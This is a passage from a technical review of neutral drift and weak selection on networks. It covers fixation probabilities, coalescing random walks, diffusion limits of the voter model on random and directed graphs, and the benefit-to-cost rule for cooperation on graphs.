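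If birth rates can differ between sites, K can be anywhere from 0 to nearly Nu. Suppose a hub sends offspring to the other sites, receives none from them, and sometimes replaces its own occupant with its own offspring. Only a mutation at the hub can then take over, and it is certain to do so. If half of all births happen at the hub, half of all new mutations arise there and take over, so K is Nu/2.

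One biological example is the lining of the mouse intestine, which has many small pits called crypts. Each crypt has about 250 cells and replaces them about once a day, but only about five stem cells at the bottom can supply its future population. These stem cells replace one another around a ring, each about once in ten days. Allen and colleagues calculate that neutral mutations take over a crypt at a rate of 0.1u per day, where u is the mutation probability per cell division. This is a tenth of the rate in a well-mixed crypt. The calculation agrees with experiments in which a genetic marker mutated with probability about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per cell division and mutants took over at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per crypt per day.

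The same paper applies the theory to ideas that people copy on Twitter. It uses 973 networks of 3 to 241 people, each made up of the accounts that one person followed. At each step a follower adopts the idea of someone they follow or, rarely, turns it into a new one. The average K was 0.56u, and only 19 networks had K above u. This result depends on assuming that people who receive more ideas also invent more. If everyone invented ideas equally often, K would equal u on all 973 networks.

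If genetic mutations build up with time instead of arising at each birth, they appear at the same rate at every site, and Kimura's rule holds on every network. Real organisms may lie between the two cases. In humans, for example, the number of mutations a child inherits from the father increases with his age, while the number from the mother seems to be constant per birth.

The neutral baseline also depends on where newcomers arise. In 2021 Allen and colleagues examined all 11,716,571 connected networks of ten sites under birth-death updating and calculated how much a small constant advantage adds to the fixation probability. When newcomers arise at random sites, the advantage adds more than it does in a well-mixed population on about 94 per cent of the networks. When they arise at birth, it adds more on only 2,117 networks, or 0.02 per cent.

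On 99.6 per cent of the networks, an advantage raises the fixation probability of a newcomer that appears at birth by less than it would in a well-mixed population, but the gain is larger in proportion to the network's own neutral fixation probability. These networks therefore seem to weaken selection if the baseline is 1/N, the neutral probability in a well-mixed population, and to strengthen it if the baseline is their own neutral probability. Advantageous mutations accumulate more slowly on them than in a well-mixed population, but neutral mutations slow down even more.

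## When a large network drifts like a well-mixed population, 2012 to 2026

Cox's theorem covers tori of two or more dimensions. Its proof depends on two ancestral walks wandering over the whole network many times before they meet. This also happens on many other networks, so the share of newcomers should follow the Wright-Fisher diffusion on them too. Roberto Oliveira proved results of this kind for the ancestral walks in papers from 2012 and 2013, and Chen and colleagues then proved them for the share itself.

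### Mixing before meeting

A random walk's position depends less on its starting site over time. The mixing time is the time after which, from any starting site, the walk's chance of being in any given set of sites is within 1/(2e), about 0.18, of the long-run chance under π.

If two walks start at sites drawn independently from π and mix much faster than they meet, the argument for the torus applies. The meeting time is therefore nearly exponential, and the mergers of several walks follow Kingman's coalescent.

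Oliveira's theorems make this argument exact, even for walks that start from every site at once. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2023), in *Meeting, Coalescence and Consensus Time on Random Directed Graphs*, give his condition in a simplified form:

(mixing time) × (largest value of π) × (ln N)⁵ tends to 0 as N grows.

Under this condition, the time until all the walks have merged, divided by the mean meeting time of two walks, has the same limiting distribution as on the complete graph, with mean 2. If each site starts with A independently with the same probability, replacing N with twice the mean meeting time in the complete graph's formula gives the mean consensus time. For a probability of one half, the mean consensus time is about 1.39 times the mean meeting time.

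### Why the meeting time sets the clock

Let y be the share of A with each site weighted by π. Then y(1 − y) is the chance that two sites drawn independently from π hold A and B, in that order. If each site starts as A independently with probability u, the chance that any two given sites hold A and B at time t is u(1 − u) times the chance that their ancestral walks have not met by then, so the average of y(1 − y) at time t is u(1 − u) times the chance that the walks from two sites drawn from π have not met.

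In the Wright-Fisher diffusion, the same average at time s is u(1 − u)e^(−s). If y follows this diffusion when γ units of time on the network count as one unit for the diffusion, the two averages must agree. The meeting time must then be close to exponential, and γ must be its mean. The mean meeting time on the complete graph is about N/2, so a network with mean meeting time γ drifts like a well-mixed population of size 2γ.

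The same identity rules out some networks. Two draws from π pick the same site with probability Σπ², the sum of the squares of π over all sites, and such a pair has already met at time 0. An exponential time is never exactly 0, so Σπ² must vanish as the network grows. This happens exactly when the largest value of π vanishes, because Σπ² lies between the square of that value and the value itself.

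The first theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns the speed of drift at each moment. When site x switches type, y changes by π(x), and the variance of y grows by π(x)². The variance rate is therefore

V = the sum over x of π(x)² × (the fraction of x's neighbours that hold the other type),

a weighted count of the neighbouring pairs that disagree. In the diffusion, the rate is y(1 − y). Suppose Σπ² vanishes and the sites start with independent types. The theorem then states that the path of y converges to the diffusion if and only if, over every fixed stretch of rescaled time, the total of γV and the total of y(1 − y) differ by an amount that tends to 0. Only the totals have to match, so V may fluctuate rapidly while types rearrange locally.

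On regular graphs, the clock follows from what happens to neighbours. Chen and colleagues derive that walks from the two ends of a random link take exactly (N − 1)/2 time units on average to meet, whatever the regular graph. On a network that mixes quickly, some of these pairs meet almost at once, and the rest, a fraction g, separate and then need a full mean meeting time. Hence g × γ is about N/2, and

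γ = N/(2g).

On the cubic torus g is 0.66, which gives the 0.758N of Cox's theorem.

### Two conditions one can check

The first theorem is hard to apply directly because V depends on the whole configuration. The second theorem instead uses conditions on a single random walk and a pair of walks. With time measured in units of the mean meeting time, the path of y converges to the diffusion if Σπ² and the ratio of mixing time to mean meeting time both tend to 0.

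For undirected networks there is an alternative based on the spectral gap, the rate at which the slowest-fading trace of a walk's starting position disappears. One divided by the gap is the relaxation time, which is never longer than the mixing time. When every site copies at rate 1, the condition is that Σπ² vanishes and that

(relaxation time)/γ × ln(max{e, γ × largest value of π})

tends to 0. If the spectral gap stays above some positive constant as the network grows, it is enough that Σπ² vanishes.

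Convergence of the path does not determine when consensus occurs, because the share could stay very close to 1 for a long time while a few dissenting sites survive. Chen and colleagues prove that the consensus time has the expected limit if and only if the time for the walks from all sites to merge does, and Oliveira's theorem establishes the limit for the merging time.

### Four networks

The table applies the test to four networks, with N large. The third consists of two complete graphs of equal size, and when a site copies, it copies a site in the other graph with probability ε.

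| Network | Largest value of π | Relaxation time | Mean meeting time | Diffusion limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 4-regular graph | 1/N | 7.5 | 0.75N | yes |
| Ring | 1/N | 0.051N² | 0.083N² | no |
| Two groups | 1/N | 1/(2ε) | N/2 + 1/(4ε) | only if εN grows without limit |
| Star | 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 | no |

**Random regular graphs.** A random 4-regular graph with a million sites has a relaxation time of about 7.5 and a mean meeting time of about 750,000. The meeting time follows from the local structure. Around a typical site, a random k-regular graph has no short loops, so the distance between two walks usually rises by one with probability (k − 1)/k and falls by one with probability 1/k. Two walks on neighbouring sites therefore separate without meeting with probability (k − 2)/(k − 1), and

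γ = N(k − 1)/(2(k − 2)).

With four neighbours per site, the network drifts like a well-mixed population of size 1.5N. With three, it drifts like one of size 2N. The degree-moment formula of Sood and colleagues gives a size of N in both cases because it does not account for the recent common ancestry of neighbours.

Chen and colleagues also show that hypercubes meet the condition for drifting like a well-mixed population. A 20-dimensional hypercube has about a million sites, a relaxation time of only 10, and a mean meeting time close to N/2.

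On a ring, however large, the relaxation time is 61 per cent of the mean meeting time. This violates the sufficient conditions for the diffusion limit but does not rule the limit out. The limit fails because the meeting time is not exponential, and rescaling time cannot change that. About 21 per cent of pairs meet within a tenth of the mean meeting time, compared with 9.5 per cent for an exponential time, because walks that start close together usually meet before they spread out.

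A large ring can drift like a well-mixed population if sites copy over long enough distances. Chen and colleagues let each site copy any of the m nearest sites on either side, and prove that the diffusion limit holds if m grows faster than √N, where N is the number of sites. On a ring of a million sites, m would have to be well above 1,000.

In a network of two groups, two walks that start in the same group take N/2 time units to meet on average for large N, whatever the value of ε. If they start in different groups, they first take an average of 1/(2ε) to get into the same one. The relaxation time divided by the mean meeting time is then 2/(1 + 2εN), which tends to zero only if εN, the total rate of copying between the groups, grows without limit.

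Sood and colleagues simulated two groups of 10,000 sites. With 100 links per site to the other group, εN is 198 and the ratio is 0.005. With one such link per site, εN is 2 and the ratio is 0.4, which explains why the two groups' shares wandered almost independently. If εN is close to 0, half of all pairs typically meet after about N/4 time units and the other half wait about 1/(2ε), so the meeting time is far from exponential.

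Yerlanov, Kilpatrick and Rodríguez (2026), in *Modularity, asymmetry, and polarization shape consensus speed in the voter model*, study two groups under a slightly different rule. Each step picks a pair of sites, and if they disagree, each switches with probability p, independently of the other. Pairs within a group have weight 1 − c and pairs between the groups have weight c. For groups of equal size, the difference between the groups in the share of sites holding a given opinion shrinks on a time scale of 1/(2pc). The common share then drifts on a time scale of N/(p(1 − p)), which does not depend on c. The value of c therefore matters little unless it is small enough that 1/(2pc) is comparable with N.

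Their simulations agree. With 500 sites, the consensus time hardly changes with c until the groups are nearly disconnected, then rises sharply. If the groups have unequal sizes and start with opposite majorities, an intermediate c can bring consensus sooner than either extreme. These results come from asymptotic expansions and numerical work, not a limit theorem.

On a star, the hub has π = 1/2 however many leaves there are, so Σπ² tends to 1/4 as the number of leaves grows. The weighted share jumps by one half whenever the hub switches type, so it cannot follow a continuous path. Two random walks meet after about 1.25 time units on average, because they keep returning to the hub.

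### One-way links

Once the conditions hold, only the mean meeting time remains to be calculated. Avena and colleagues calculated it for large random directed networks. Each site has a given number of sites it can copy and a given number that can copy it, and the links are otherwise random. Every site can copy at least two others, and all these numbers stay below a fixed bound as the network grows.

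Such networks mix in a time of order ln N, and the largest value of π is at most a power of ln N divided by N, so Oliveira's condition holds with probability approaching 1. Although π depends on the entire network, not just on the degrees nearby, Avena and colleagues proved that the mean meeting time approaches N/2 times an explicit constant, which depends on only four averages of the degrees. Limits for the merging time and the consensus time follow from Oliveira's theorems.

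If every site has k sites to copy and k sites that can copy it, the network drifts like a well-mixed population of size

N × √(k/(k − 1)).

For k = 3 this is 1.22N, compared with 2N for an undirected network with three neighbours per site and 1.25N for one with six. One-way links speed up drift because a walk cannot step back along the link it just took, so two neighbouring walks are less likely to meet.

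Their formula also shows the effect of unequal degrees. In these examples, sites have an average of three others to copy, and each variant splits the population in half.

| Sites it can copy | Sites that can copy it | Equivalent well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for all | 3 for all | 1.22N |
| 2 or 4 | 3 for all | 1.19N |
| 2 or 4 | the same number | 1.08N |
| 3 for all | 2 or 4 | 1.05N |
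| 2 or 4 | 4 or 2, in reverse | 0.96N |

Drift is faster when some sites have more copiers than others, because those sites then hold a larger share of π. It is fastest in the last row, where the sites with the most copiers each have only two sites to copy. Each of those two receives a large share of that site's weight, which makes π even more unequal. For this case, Avena and colleagues ran the process 100,000 times on one network of 1,000 sites and compared the meeting, merging and consensus times with their predicted distributions.

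### Links that change

Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Voter Model on Random Regular Graphs with Random Rewiring*, start from a random k-regular graph with k at least 3. From time to time, two links break and their four loose ends reconnect at random, so that each link lasts for an average time of 1/r. The degrees never change. The theorem of Chen and colleagues applies to fixed networks, so the 2025 paper extends its proof to this case. The share of A follows a diffusion with variance rate

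2s × y(1 − y)/N,

where s is the speed of drift relative to the complete graph. Its formula is a continued fraction:

s = 1 − D/√(k − 1), with D = 1/(a₁ − 1/(a₂ − 1/(a₃ − …))) and aᵢ = (2 + ir) × k/(2√(k − 1)).

The speed always increases with the rewiring rate r and with the degree k. At r = 0 it is (k − 2)/(k − 1), as on a fixed random regular graph. With three neighbours per site the formula gives:

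| Rewiring rate r | Speed s | Equivalent well-mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00N |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 1.73N |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.32N |
| 10 | 0.94 | 1.06N |

At r = 1, a link lasts on average as long as a site waits between copies, and this already removes about half of the slowdown. Rewiring separates sites that have recently copied each other, so neighbours disagree more often. If the initial density is u, two neighbours disagree with average probability 2u(1 − u)s at times much longer than 1 but much shorter than N.

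Avena and colleagues proved the limit for the path of the share, but only expect the corresponding result for the consensus time. (The mean they print is twice what the complete graph's formula gives with N/s in place of N. The factor of two should not be there, since s = 1 must reproduce the value for the complete graph.)

For networks that change arbitrarily but keep their degrees fixed, only bounds on the consensus time are available. Rocha Avila and colleagues base theirs on conductance. For each set of sites with at most half the total degree, they consider the fraction of the set's degree that belongs to links leaving it. The conductance is the smallest such fraction. It is 0 at any moment when the network is disconnected.

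Their temporal version, Φ, looks at windows of several steps. Every set must have a good moment somewhere in each window, though different sets may have theirs at different moments. The fraction guaranteed in this way, divided by the length of the window, gives Φ when the window length is the best possible. They proved that, with probability at least 1/2, consensus takes at most a constant times

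(number of links)/(smallest degree × Φ)

steps, and they checked the proof by computer in the Lean proof language. For sites paired at random at each step, this gives a time of order N, although the network is disconnected at every moment.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a ring of N sites alternates between the two ways to split its sites into adjacent pairs, keeping each for T steps, where T is at least (ln N)². If one type holds a single arc, each end of the arc almost always settles within a phase and stays put until the next, so it moves by at most one site in T steps. Consensus then takes time at least of order TN², which matches the bound.

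On other networks the bound can be far too high. A cubic torus of side L has conductance of order 1/L, so the bound is of order L⁴, but the consensus time is of order L³. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it also doesn't give the time scale for a diffusion approximation.

### Networks with hubs and slow mixing

Conditions based on mixing are hardest to meet when a network has both a spatial layout and a few very well-connected sites, as hyperbolic random graphs do. These graphs have about N sites placed at random on a disk in the hyperbolic plane, where area grows exponentially with distance, and a link between any two sites closer than a certain distance. Sites near the centre have the most links. The fraction of sites with k neighbours falls like k^(−τ), and *The voter model on the hyperbolic graph* (Fernley and Hirsch, 2026) considers the case where τ is between 2 and 3.

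They proved that the mean consensus time on the largest connected part is of order

N^(2(τ − 2)/(τ − 1)).

The degree-moment formula predicts the same exponent, although it assumes random links. The result gives the order of growth with probability arbitrarily close to 1, but not the constant factor.

Combining their estimates with the theorem of Chen and colleagues gives the diffusion limit. The mixing time is at most of order N^(τ − 2), up to powers of ln N, which is shorter than the mean meeting time throughout the range of τ. For τ = 2.5, this bound is N^(1/2), up to the same logarithmic factors, and the mean meeting time is of order N^(2/3). Each site's share of π also tends to zero as N grows. The bound on the mixing time is too weak to satisfy Oliveira's condition, so it does not give the exact distribution of the consensus time.

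Fernley and Hirsch also let a site with k neighbours copy at rate k^φ. Well-connected sites then change type more often and have less influence on the outcome. For φ below 3 − τ, the consensus exponent rises to 2 − (2 − φ)/(τ − 1), which is 5/6 when τ = 2.5 and φ = 0.25. The consensus time is of order N/ln N at φ = 3 − τ and of order N for larger φ.

A general bound explains half of this agreement with the degree-moment formula. Chen and colleagues proved that when all sites copy at rate 1, the mean meeting time is at least

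(1 − Σπ²)²/(4Σπ²).

The degree-moment formula implies a mean meeting time of 1/(2Σπ²). When Σπ² is small, drift on an undirected network can be at most about twice as fast as the formula predicts, but it can be much slower, as on the ring.

Fernley and Hirsch cite another 2026 paper in which slow mixing does change the exponent. It considers random networks with about one neighbour per site on average, where the largest connected part has about N^(2/3) sites and is almost a tree. The degree-moment formula predicts a consensus time of order N^(2/3) for this part, but the actual order is N, the same as the mixing time. With slightly more links, the mixing time is short compared with the predicted consensus time, but the actual consensus time is still of a higher order than predicted.

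## The benefit-to-cost rule from neutral neighbour correlations, 2006 to 2009

Under neutral drift, a lone newcomer at a random site has a fixation probability of 1/N on any connected undirected network. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, asked when the payoffs of the donation game raise a lone cooperator's fixation probability above 1/N. For large k-regular graphs and weak selection, the answer depends on the update rule.

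| Update rule | Selection favours a lone cooperator if |
|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | never |

Under imitation, a randomly chosen individual keeps its own strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with probability proportional to fitness. Under all three update rules, a player's payoff is the sum over its k neighbours, so a cooperator's total cost is ck. When a lone cooperator among defectors is more likely to fix than a neutral mutant, a lone defector among cooperators is less likely to, and vice versa.

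### A row of cooperators on a ring

On a ring, where k = 2, the descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken row, so the row can change only at its two ends. In a long row, a cooperator in the interior earns 2b − 2c and a cooperator at either end earns b − 2c. The defector next to that end earns b, and the defector beyond it earns nothing.

Under death-birth updating, the row of cooperators can grow when the first defector dies. The last cooperator, with payoff b − 2c, then competes for the empty site with the second defector, whose payoff is 0. The row can shrink when the last cooperator dies. A cooperator from inside the row, with payoff 2b − 2c, then competes with the first defector, whose payoff is b. The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is b − 2c in both cases, so the row tends to grow if b/c > 2.

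Under birth-death updating, the row of cooperators grows when the last cooperator's offspring replaces the first defector, and shrinks when the first defector's offspring replaces the last cooperator. The cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the cooperator earns 2c less however large b is.

A lone cooperator is at a disadvantage under either rule because it receives no benefit. In a large population, the many later stages of its spread outweigh this first stage. On other graphs, one cooperator's descendants break up into irregular patches, so Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation.

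### Fast correlations and a slow share

The method, pair approximation, goes back to work by Matsuda and co-authors on a lattice model of competing species. It describes the whole population by the share of cooperators, x, and the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, q(C|C). These two numbers determine q(C|D), the chance that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. The approximation assumes that a site's neighbours are independent of one another once the site's own type is known, so the frequency of any larger pattern follows from the frequencies of pairs.

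Consider how the number of links between cooperators changes when w = 0.

- A defector's site turns cooperative by copying a cooperating neighbour. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance q(C|D), so the number of such links rises by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average.
- A cooperator's site turns to defection by copying a defecting neighbour. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with chance q(C|C), so the number falls by (k − 1)q(C|C) on average.

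The two events are equally frequent under neutral drift. The correlations therefore stop changing when

q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

Averaging over all sites must give back x, that is, x = x q(C|C) + (1 − x) q(C|D). Hence

q(C|C) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

Under the pair equations with four neighbours per site, the correlations come close to this value within a few time units. The expected value of x changes only at a rate proportional to w, and random drift takes a time of order N to change x appreciably. The correlations therefore stay close to the neutral value for the current x. Payoffs shift them by an amount of order w, which affects the expected change in x only at order w².

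### The same value in the voter model

The voter model gives this formula directly on an infinite tree in which every site has k neighbours. Ancestral walks from two neighbouring sites never meet with probability (k − 2)/(k − 1), as on a large random regular graph, so they meet with probability h = 1/(k − 1). A cooperator's neighbour cooperates if the two walks meet, or if they never meet and the neighbour's founder was a cooperator, so q(C|C) = h + (1 − h)x.

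Avena, Baldasso and colleagues (2022), in *Discordant edges for the voter model on regular random graphs*, derived an exact formula for how disagreement on random regular graphs falls to its settled level. Pair approximation gets the speed of this fall wrong. With three neighbours per site and independent starting types, disagreement after five time units is still about 7 per cent above its settled level, but the pair equations give 2 per cent. Under weak selection, only the settled level matters.

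On lattices the approximation's settled level is itself wrong, because a lattice has many short loops through which two walks can meet again. On the cubic lattice (k = 6), two walks that start at neighbouring sites meet with probability 0.34, but the approximation gives 0.2.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's neighbour cooperates, pair approximation | The same, voter equilibrium on the cubic lattice |
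|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.347 |
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.406 |
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.670 |

The approximation's error is larger in two dimensions. On a 100 × 100 torus, neighbours in the voter model disagree roughly a third as often as in a well-mixed population, while the approximation gives two thirds.

### From correlations to the threshold

When a site falls vacant under death-birth updating, selection matters only if both types are among its neighbours. A competing cooperator pays ck. Of its k − 1 neighbours other than the vacant site, (k − 1)q(C|C) cooperate on average, compared with (k − 1)q(C|D) for a competing defector. By the balance condition the difference is exactly one. The vacant site itself contributed equally to both, so the cooperator's payoff exceeds the defector's by

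b − ck.

The cooperator pays for k neighbours and in return has one more cooperating neighbour than its rival.

The chance that two randomly drawn neighbours of the vacant site are a cooperator and a defector, in that order, is x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1). Per unit of time, the mean change and variance of x are therefore

M = w(b − ck) × x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1),

V = (2/N) × x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

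Kimura's equation then gives the fixation probability from a starting share x. The common factor cancels, and for small w

P(x) = x + (wN/2)(b − ck) x(1 − x).

A lone cooperator takes over with probability about 1/N + (w/2)(b − ck). With N = 1,000, k = 4, c = 1 and w = 0.0001, the probability is 0.00105 for b = 5 and 0.00095 for b = 3, compared with 0.001 under neutral drift.

Because of the cancellation, the frequency of mixed neighbourhoods affects only the speed, which is one reason why wrong correlations on lattices can still give the right threshold. The other reason is that a competing cooperator has exactly one extra cooperating neighbour on the cubic lattice as well, which follows from identities that Durrett derived for the ancestral walks. Loops in the lattice give two neighbours of a vacant site relatives in common, so a cooperator has more cooperating neighbours, but its rival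 gains nearly as many.

Under birth-death updating, the competitors are neighbours of each other. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector's remaining neighbour is the cooperator itself. Both therefore have the same average number of cooperating neighbours and receive the same benefits, but only the cooperator bears the cost. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two steps apart, with the vacant site between them, so the cooperator's advantage is not cancelled in this way. Imitation updating falls between the two because the current occupant's payoff counts in the contest for its own site.

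The threshold also depends on whether it is for initial invasion or for fixation. In an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, which includes empty sites as well as cooperators and defectors, a few cooperators begin to increase if b/c > k²/(k − 1), which is 5.3 for k = 4. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out that this condition concerns only the initial invasion, whereas a fixation probability covers the whole process until the last defector is replaced.

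The same calculation works for other games. Let A earn R against A and S against B, and let B earn T against A and P against B. Under death-birth updating, selection favours a lone A if

(k + 1)²R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

When k is large this becomes R + 2S > T + 2P, the one-third condition that Nowak and colleagues had found for well-mixed populations.

### The simulations of 2006

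Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on five kinds of network: rings in which each site is linked to the k/2 nearest sites on either side, two-dimensional lattices, random regular graphs, random graphs with unequal degrees, and scale-free networks, whose degrees follow a power law. For the last two, k was the average degree. They used values of k up to 10, populations of 100 or 500 sites, and w = 0.01. Each run started with one cooperator at a random site and ended when either type had taken over. They estimated each fixation probability from a million runs, building a new network every thousand runs. For N = 100, the standard error is about 1 per cent of the neutral value.

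The cooperators' fixation probability crossed 1/N at a value of b/c slightly above k, so Ohtsuki and colleagues described b/c > k as necessary but not sufficient. The gap was smaller with 500 sites than with 100, and largest on irregular networks with an average degree of 10. On regular graphs, the gap is due to finite size, because the exact threshold, proved later, is k(N − 2)/(N − 2k). For k = 10, this is 12.3 with 100 sites and 10.4 with 500.

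The evidence is weaker for irregular networks because the derivation does not apply to them. Using the average degree was a guess that worked fairly well on the networks tested, but it fails on a star. A leaf can only copy the hub, so payoffs have no effect when a leaf becomes vacant. When the hub becomes vacant, all the leaves have received the same benefit from it, but the cooperating leaves have paid c. Selection therefore works against cooperators at every value of b/c, even though the average degree of a star is below 2.

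### Measuring the neutral correlations

If weak selection (small w) leaves the correlations as they are under neutral drift, one can also measure them by simulation, which includes the effects of loops and unequal degrees. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2009) did this in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*.

1. Run the neutral process many times on the chosen kind of network. For each number i of cooperators, record the average number of links between two cooperators, between two defectors, and between a cooperator and a defector.
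2. From these averages, estimate what surrounds a vacant site on the boundary between the types, and what its neighbours earn in a given game.
3. Calculate the chances up(i) and down(i) that the number of cooperators rises or falls by one in a step.
4. Treat i as a Moran process with these chances. A lone cooperator then takes over with probability

If the number of invaders, j, changes by at most one per step, and the probabilities up(j) and down(j) of gaining or losing one depend only on j, then a single invader in a population of N reaches fixation with probability 1 / (1 + the sum over i from 1 to N − 1 of the product over j from 1 to i of down(j)/up(j)).

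If up and down are always equal, each product is 1 and the result is 1/N. The same neutral runs can be used for every game, whereas direct simulation needs new runs for each set of payoffs. The method is an approximation because step 3 averages over all configurations with the same number of cooperators, and these can differ widely.

Fu and colleagues compared the method with ten million direct simulation runs per point, using 100 sites with an average degree of 4, at b/c = 2 and b/c = 10. It matched the simulations more closely than pair approximation on both random regular graphs and scale-free networks, and it stayed accurate up to larger w on the regular graphs than on the scale-free networks. Its thresholds for regular graphs agreed with the finite-size formula, and those for scale-free networks were even higher.

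Fu and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds partly to the newcomer's position, because it usually arises at a site with few neighbours and soon disappears. But position affects a neutral newcomer just as much, and the average fixation probability of a neutral newcomer is 1/N on these networks too, so position alone cannot explain the higher thresholds. The payoffs must also be less favourable to cooperators on these networks, as they are on the star.

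They also applied the method to tit-for-tat and a strategy that always defects, with b/c = 1.5. The number of rounds tit-for-tat needs before selection favours it rises with the number of neighbours, k. For large populations, the general condition above gives 3.4 rounds for k = 4, 4.9 for k = 8, 5.7 for k = 14 and 7 in a well-mixed population.

### A derivation without a proof

Mathematicians objected that agreement with simulations was all that supported the approximation. Chen called the 2006 argument "clever, but nonrigorous" in 2013. Chen (2017), in *Wright-Fisher diffusions for evolutionary games with death-birth updating*, separates two assumptions in it:

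- the neighbours of a vacant site have independent types, each with a chance that depends only on the type of the individual that died;
- one can replace the actual surroundings of each competing neighbour with the average surroundings of its type.

The change in any local pattern depends on larger patterns, whose changes depend on still larger ones, so the equations do not close. Chen saw no way to verify the two assumptions and proved the diffusion limit for the donation game on large random regular graphs by a different method.

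Triangles are a further difficulty because the calculation treats the competitors for a site as having no other connection, but on a triangular lattice many of them are neighbours of each other. Ohtsuki and colleagues acknowledged that pair approximation applies to trees and expected some discrepancy on graphs with loops. For the donation game on regular graphs, the threshold turned out not to depend on triangles. It does depend on them in public goods games, where a whole neighbourhood shares the proceeds of its members' contributions, and Wang and colleagues note that pair approximation misses this effect.

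Even on an infinite tree, pair approximation is exact only for pairs of sites. With three sites in a row, the walks from the two ends can merge while the middle walk is elsewhere, and then the ends share a founder that the middle site does not. Pair approximation excludes this case because it assumes the ends are correlated only through the middle site. The error does not affect the donation game, because its first-order drift depends only on pairs. The condition for general games depends on triples, and so do the figures for tit-for-tat.

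The meaning of the rule was also disputed. Under Hamilton's rule, from 1964, selection favours helping relatives if b/c > 1/r, where r is genetic relatedness. Ohtsuki and colleagues noticed the resemblance and read 1/k as a measure of social relatedness. *Cyclical Altruism*, a 2007 paper that derives the result for the ring from Hamilton's theory, questions this reading. The benefits and costs in Hamilton's rule are effects on reproduction, which differ from the payoffs b and c because neighbours who gain also compete with one another. In the pair approximation itself, the correlation between neighbours is 1/(k − 1), not 1/k.

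The 2006 paper gave an exact solution only for the ring. In 2007, Taylor, Day and Wild's *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* gave an exact condition for finite graphs with a high degree of symmetry, without using pair approximation.

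## Exact first-order fixation probabilities on regular graphs, 2007 to 2016

The rule b/c > k came from an approximation for very large graphs. A calculation of relatedness first gave the exact condition for a finite graph, and the voter model later gave it for every regular graph.

### Relatedness on symmetric graphs

Taylor and colleagues considered graphs that have, for every pair of sites, a symmetry that swaps them. Rings, tori and complete graphs are examples. They used Hamilton's method, adding up the effects of one cooperative act on each individual's reproduction and weighting each effect by how closely that individual is related to the actor.

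Relatedness can be measured by letting each newborn mutate with a small probability μ and counting two individuals as related if no mutation has occurred on either line since their last common ancestor. Under neutral drift, an individual is related to a neighbour with average probability 1 − μ(N − 1). The factor N − 1 is the average number of jumps that two ancestral walks from the ends of a random link make before they meet, and each jump is a birth at which a mutation can occur. Together the walks jump twice per time unit, and they meet after (N − 1)/2 units on average.

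Under death-birth updating, a neighbour that receives a benefit gains offspring at the expense of its competitors, which are the neighbours of its own neighbours. Once the gains and losses are weighted by relatedness, an act of cooperation has a total effect proportional to

b(N/k − 2) − c(N − 2).

Selection therefore favours cooperation if

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

For large N the right-hand side approaches k. Taylor and colleagues give the example of two linked rings of 18 sites each, with three neighbours per site, where the threshold is 3.4. On the Petersen graph, which has ten sites and also three neighbours per site, it is 6.

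They tested the formula by simulation on graphs with three neighbours per site and 6 to 20 sites, with 10,000 runs for each combination of N and b/c. The formula accurately predicted when a lone cooperator would have a fixation probability above 1/N. Selection was not especially weak in these runs, since at the highest b/c a defector surrounded by cooperators was twice as fertile as an individual with no interactions.

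The derivation also covers individuals that play with one set of partners and send their offspring to another. 1/k then becomes the chance that an individual's next offspring replaces a randomly chosen partner. If an individual sends half its offspring to one neighbour and plays only with that neighbour, the threshold is close to 2 in a large population. If it instead plays with random members of the population, the benefit counts against cooperation.

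This calculation shows whether selection raises or lowers the fixation probability, but not by how much. It also requires a symmetry that most regular graphs lack.

### The neutral chance plus a correction

In 2013 Chen removed both restrictions by treating the game as a voter model perturbation, a process whose flip rates are those of the voter model plus a correction of order w. Cox, Durrett and Perkins had studied such processes on infinite lattices.

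The correction for death-birth updating is easy to write down. When a site x falls vacant, draw two of its neighbours independently at random, a candidate y and a rival y′, and then a random neighbour z of the candidate. Let s be 1 at a site with a cooperator and 0 at a site with a defector. The candidate's payoff is k times the average over z of b s(z) − c s(y). To first order in w, selection raises the chance that a cooperator fills the vacancy by w times the average of

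k × [b s(z) − c s(y)] × [s(y) − s(y′)].

The last factor is zero when the candidate and rival have the same type, because selection between them then has no effect. Let S be the average of this expression over all sites x. In a given configuration, selection raises the expected share of cooperators at rate wS.

Without selection the expected share stays constant. With selection it changes only by these increments, and at the end it equals the fixation probability. The fixation probability is therefore the starting share plus w times the total of S along the way, apart from terms of order w². The actual path depends on the payoffs, but to first order one can replace it with the neutral path, because the difference between the two is itself of order w. For n cooperators on a regular graph,

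fixation probability = n/N + w × (expected total of S over the neutral process) + terms of order w².

The proof splits every step of the process into a neutral part and a correction of order w, expands the product over all steps, and groups the terms by the number of corrections they contain. Terms with one correction give the formula. Terms with two or more sum to order w², because the chance that the neutral process has not reached fixation falls exponentially with time. The same expansion holds on any finite connected graph if each site is weighted by π. The error bound depends on the graph, so a value of w that is small enough for 100 sites may be too large for a million.

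### Meeting times do not depend on the shape of the graph

The total of S involves only pairs of sites, so the ancestral walks of two sites are enough to calculate it. Suppose first that each site independently starts as a cooperator with probability u. Two sites both cooperate at time t with probability

u − u(1 − u) × (the chance that their walks have not met by then).

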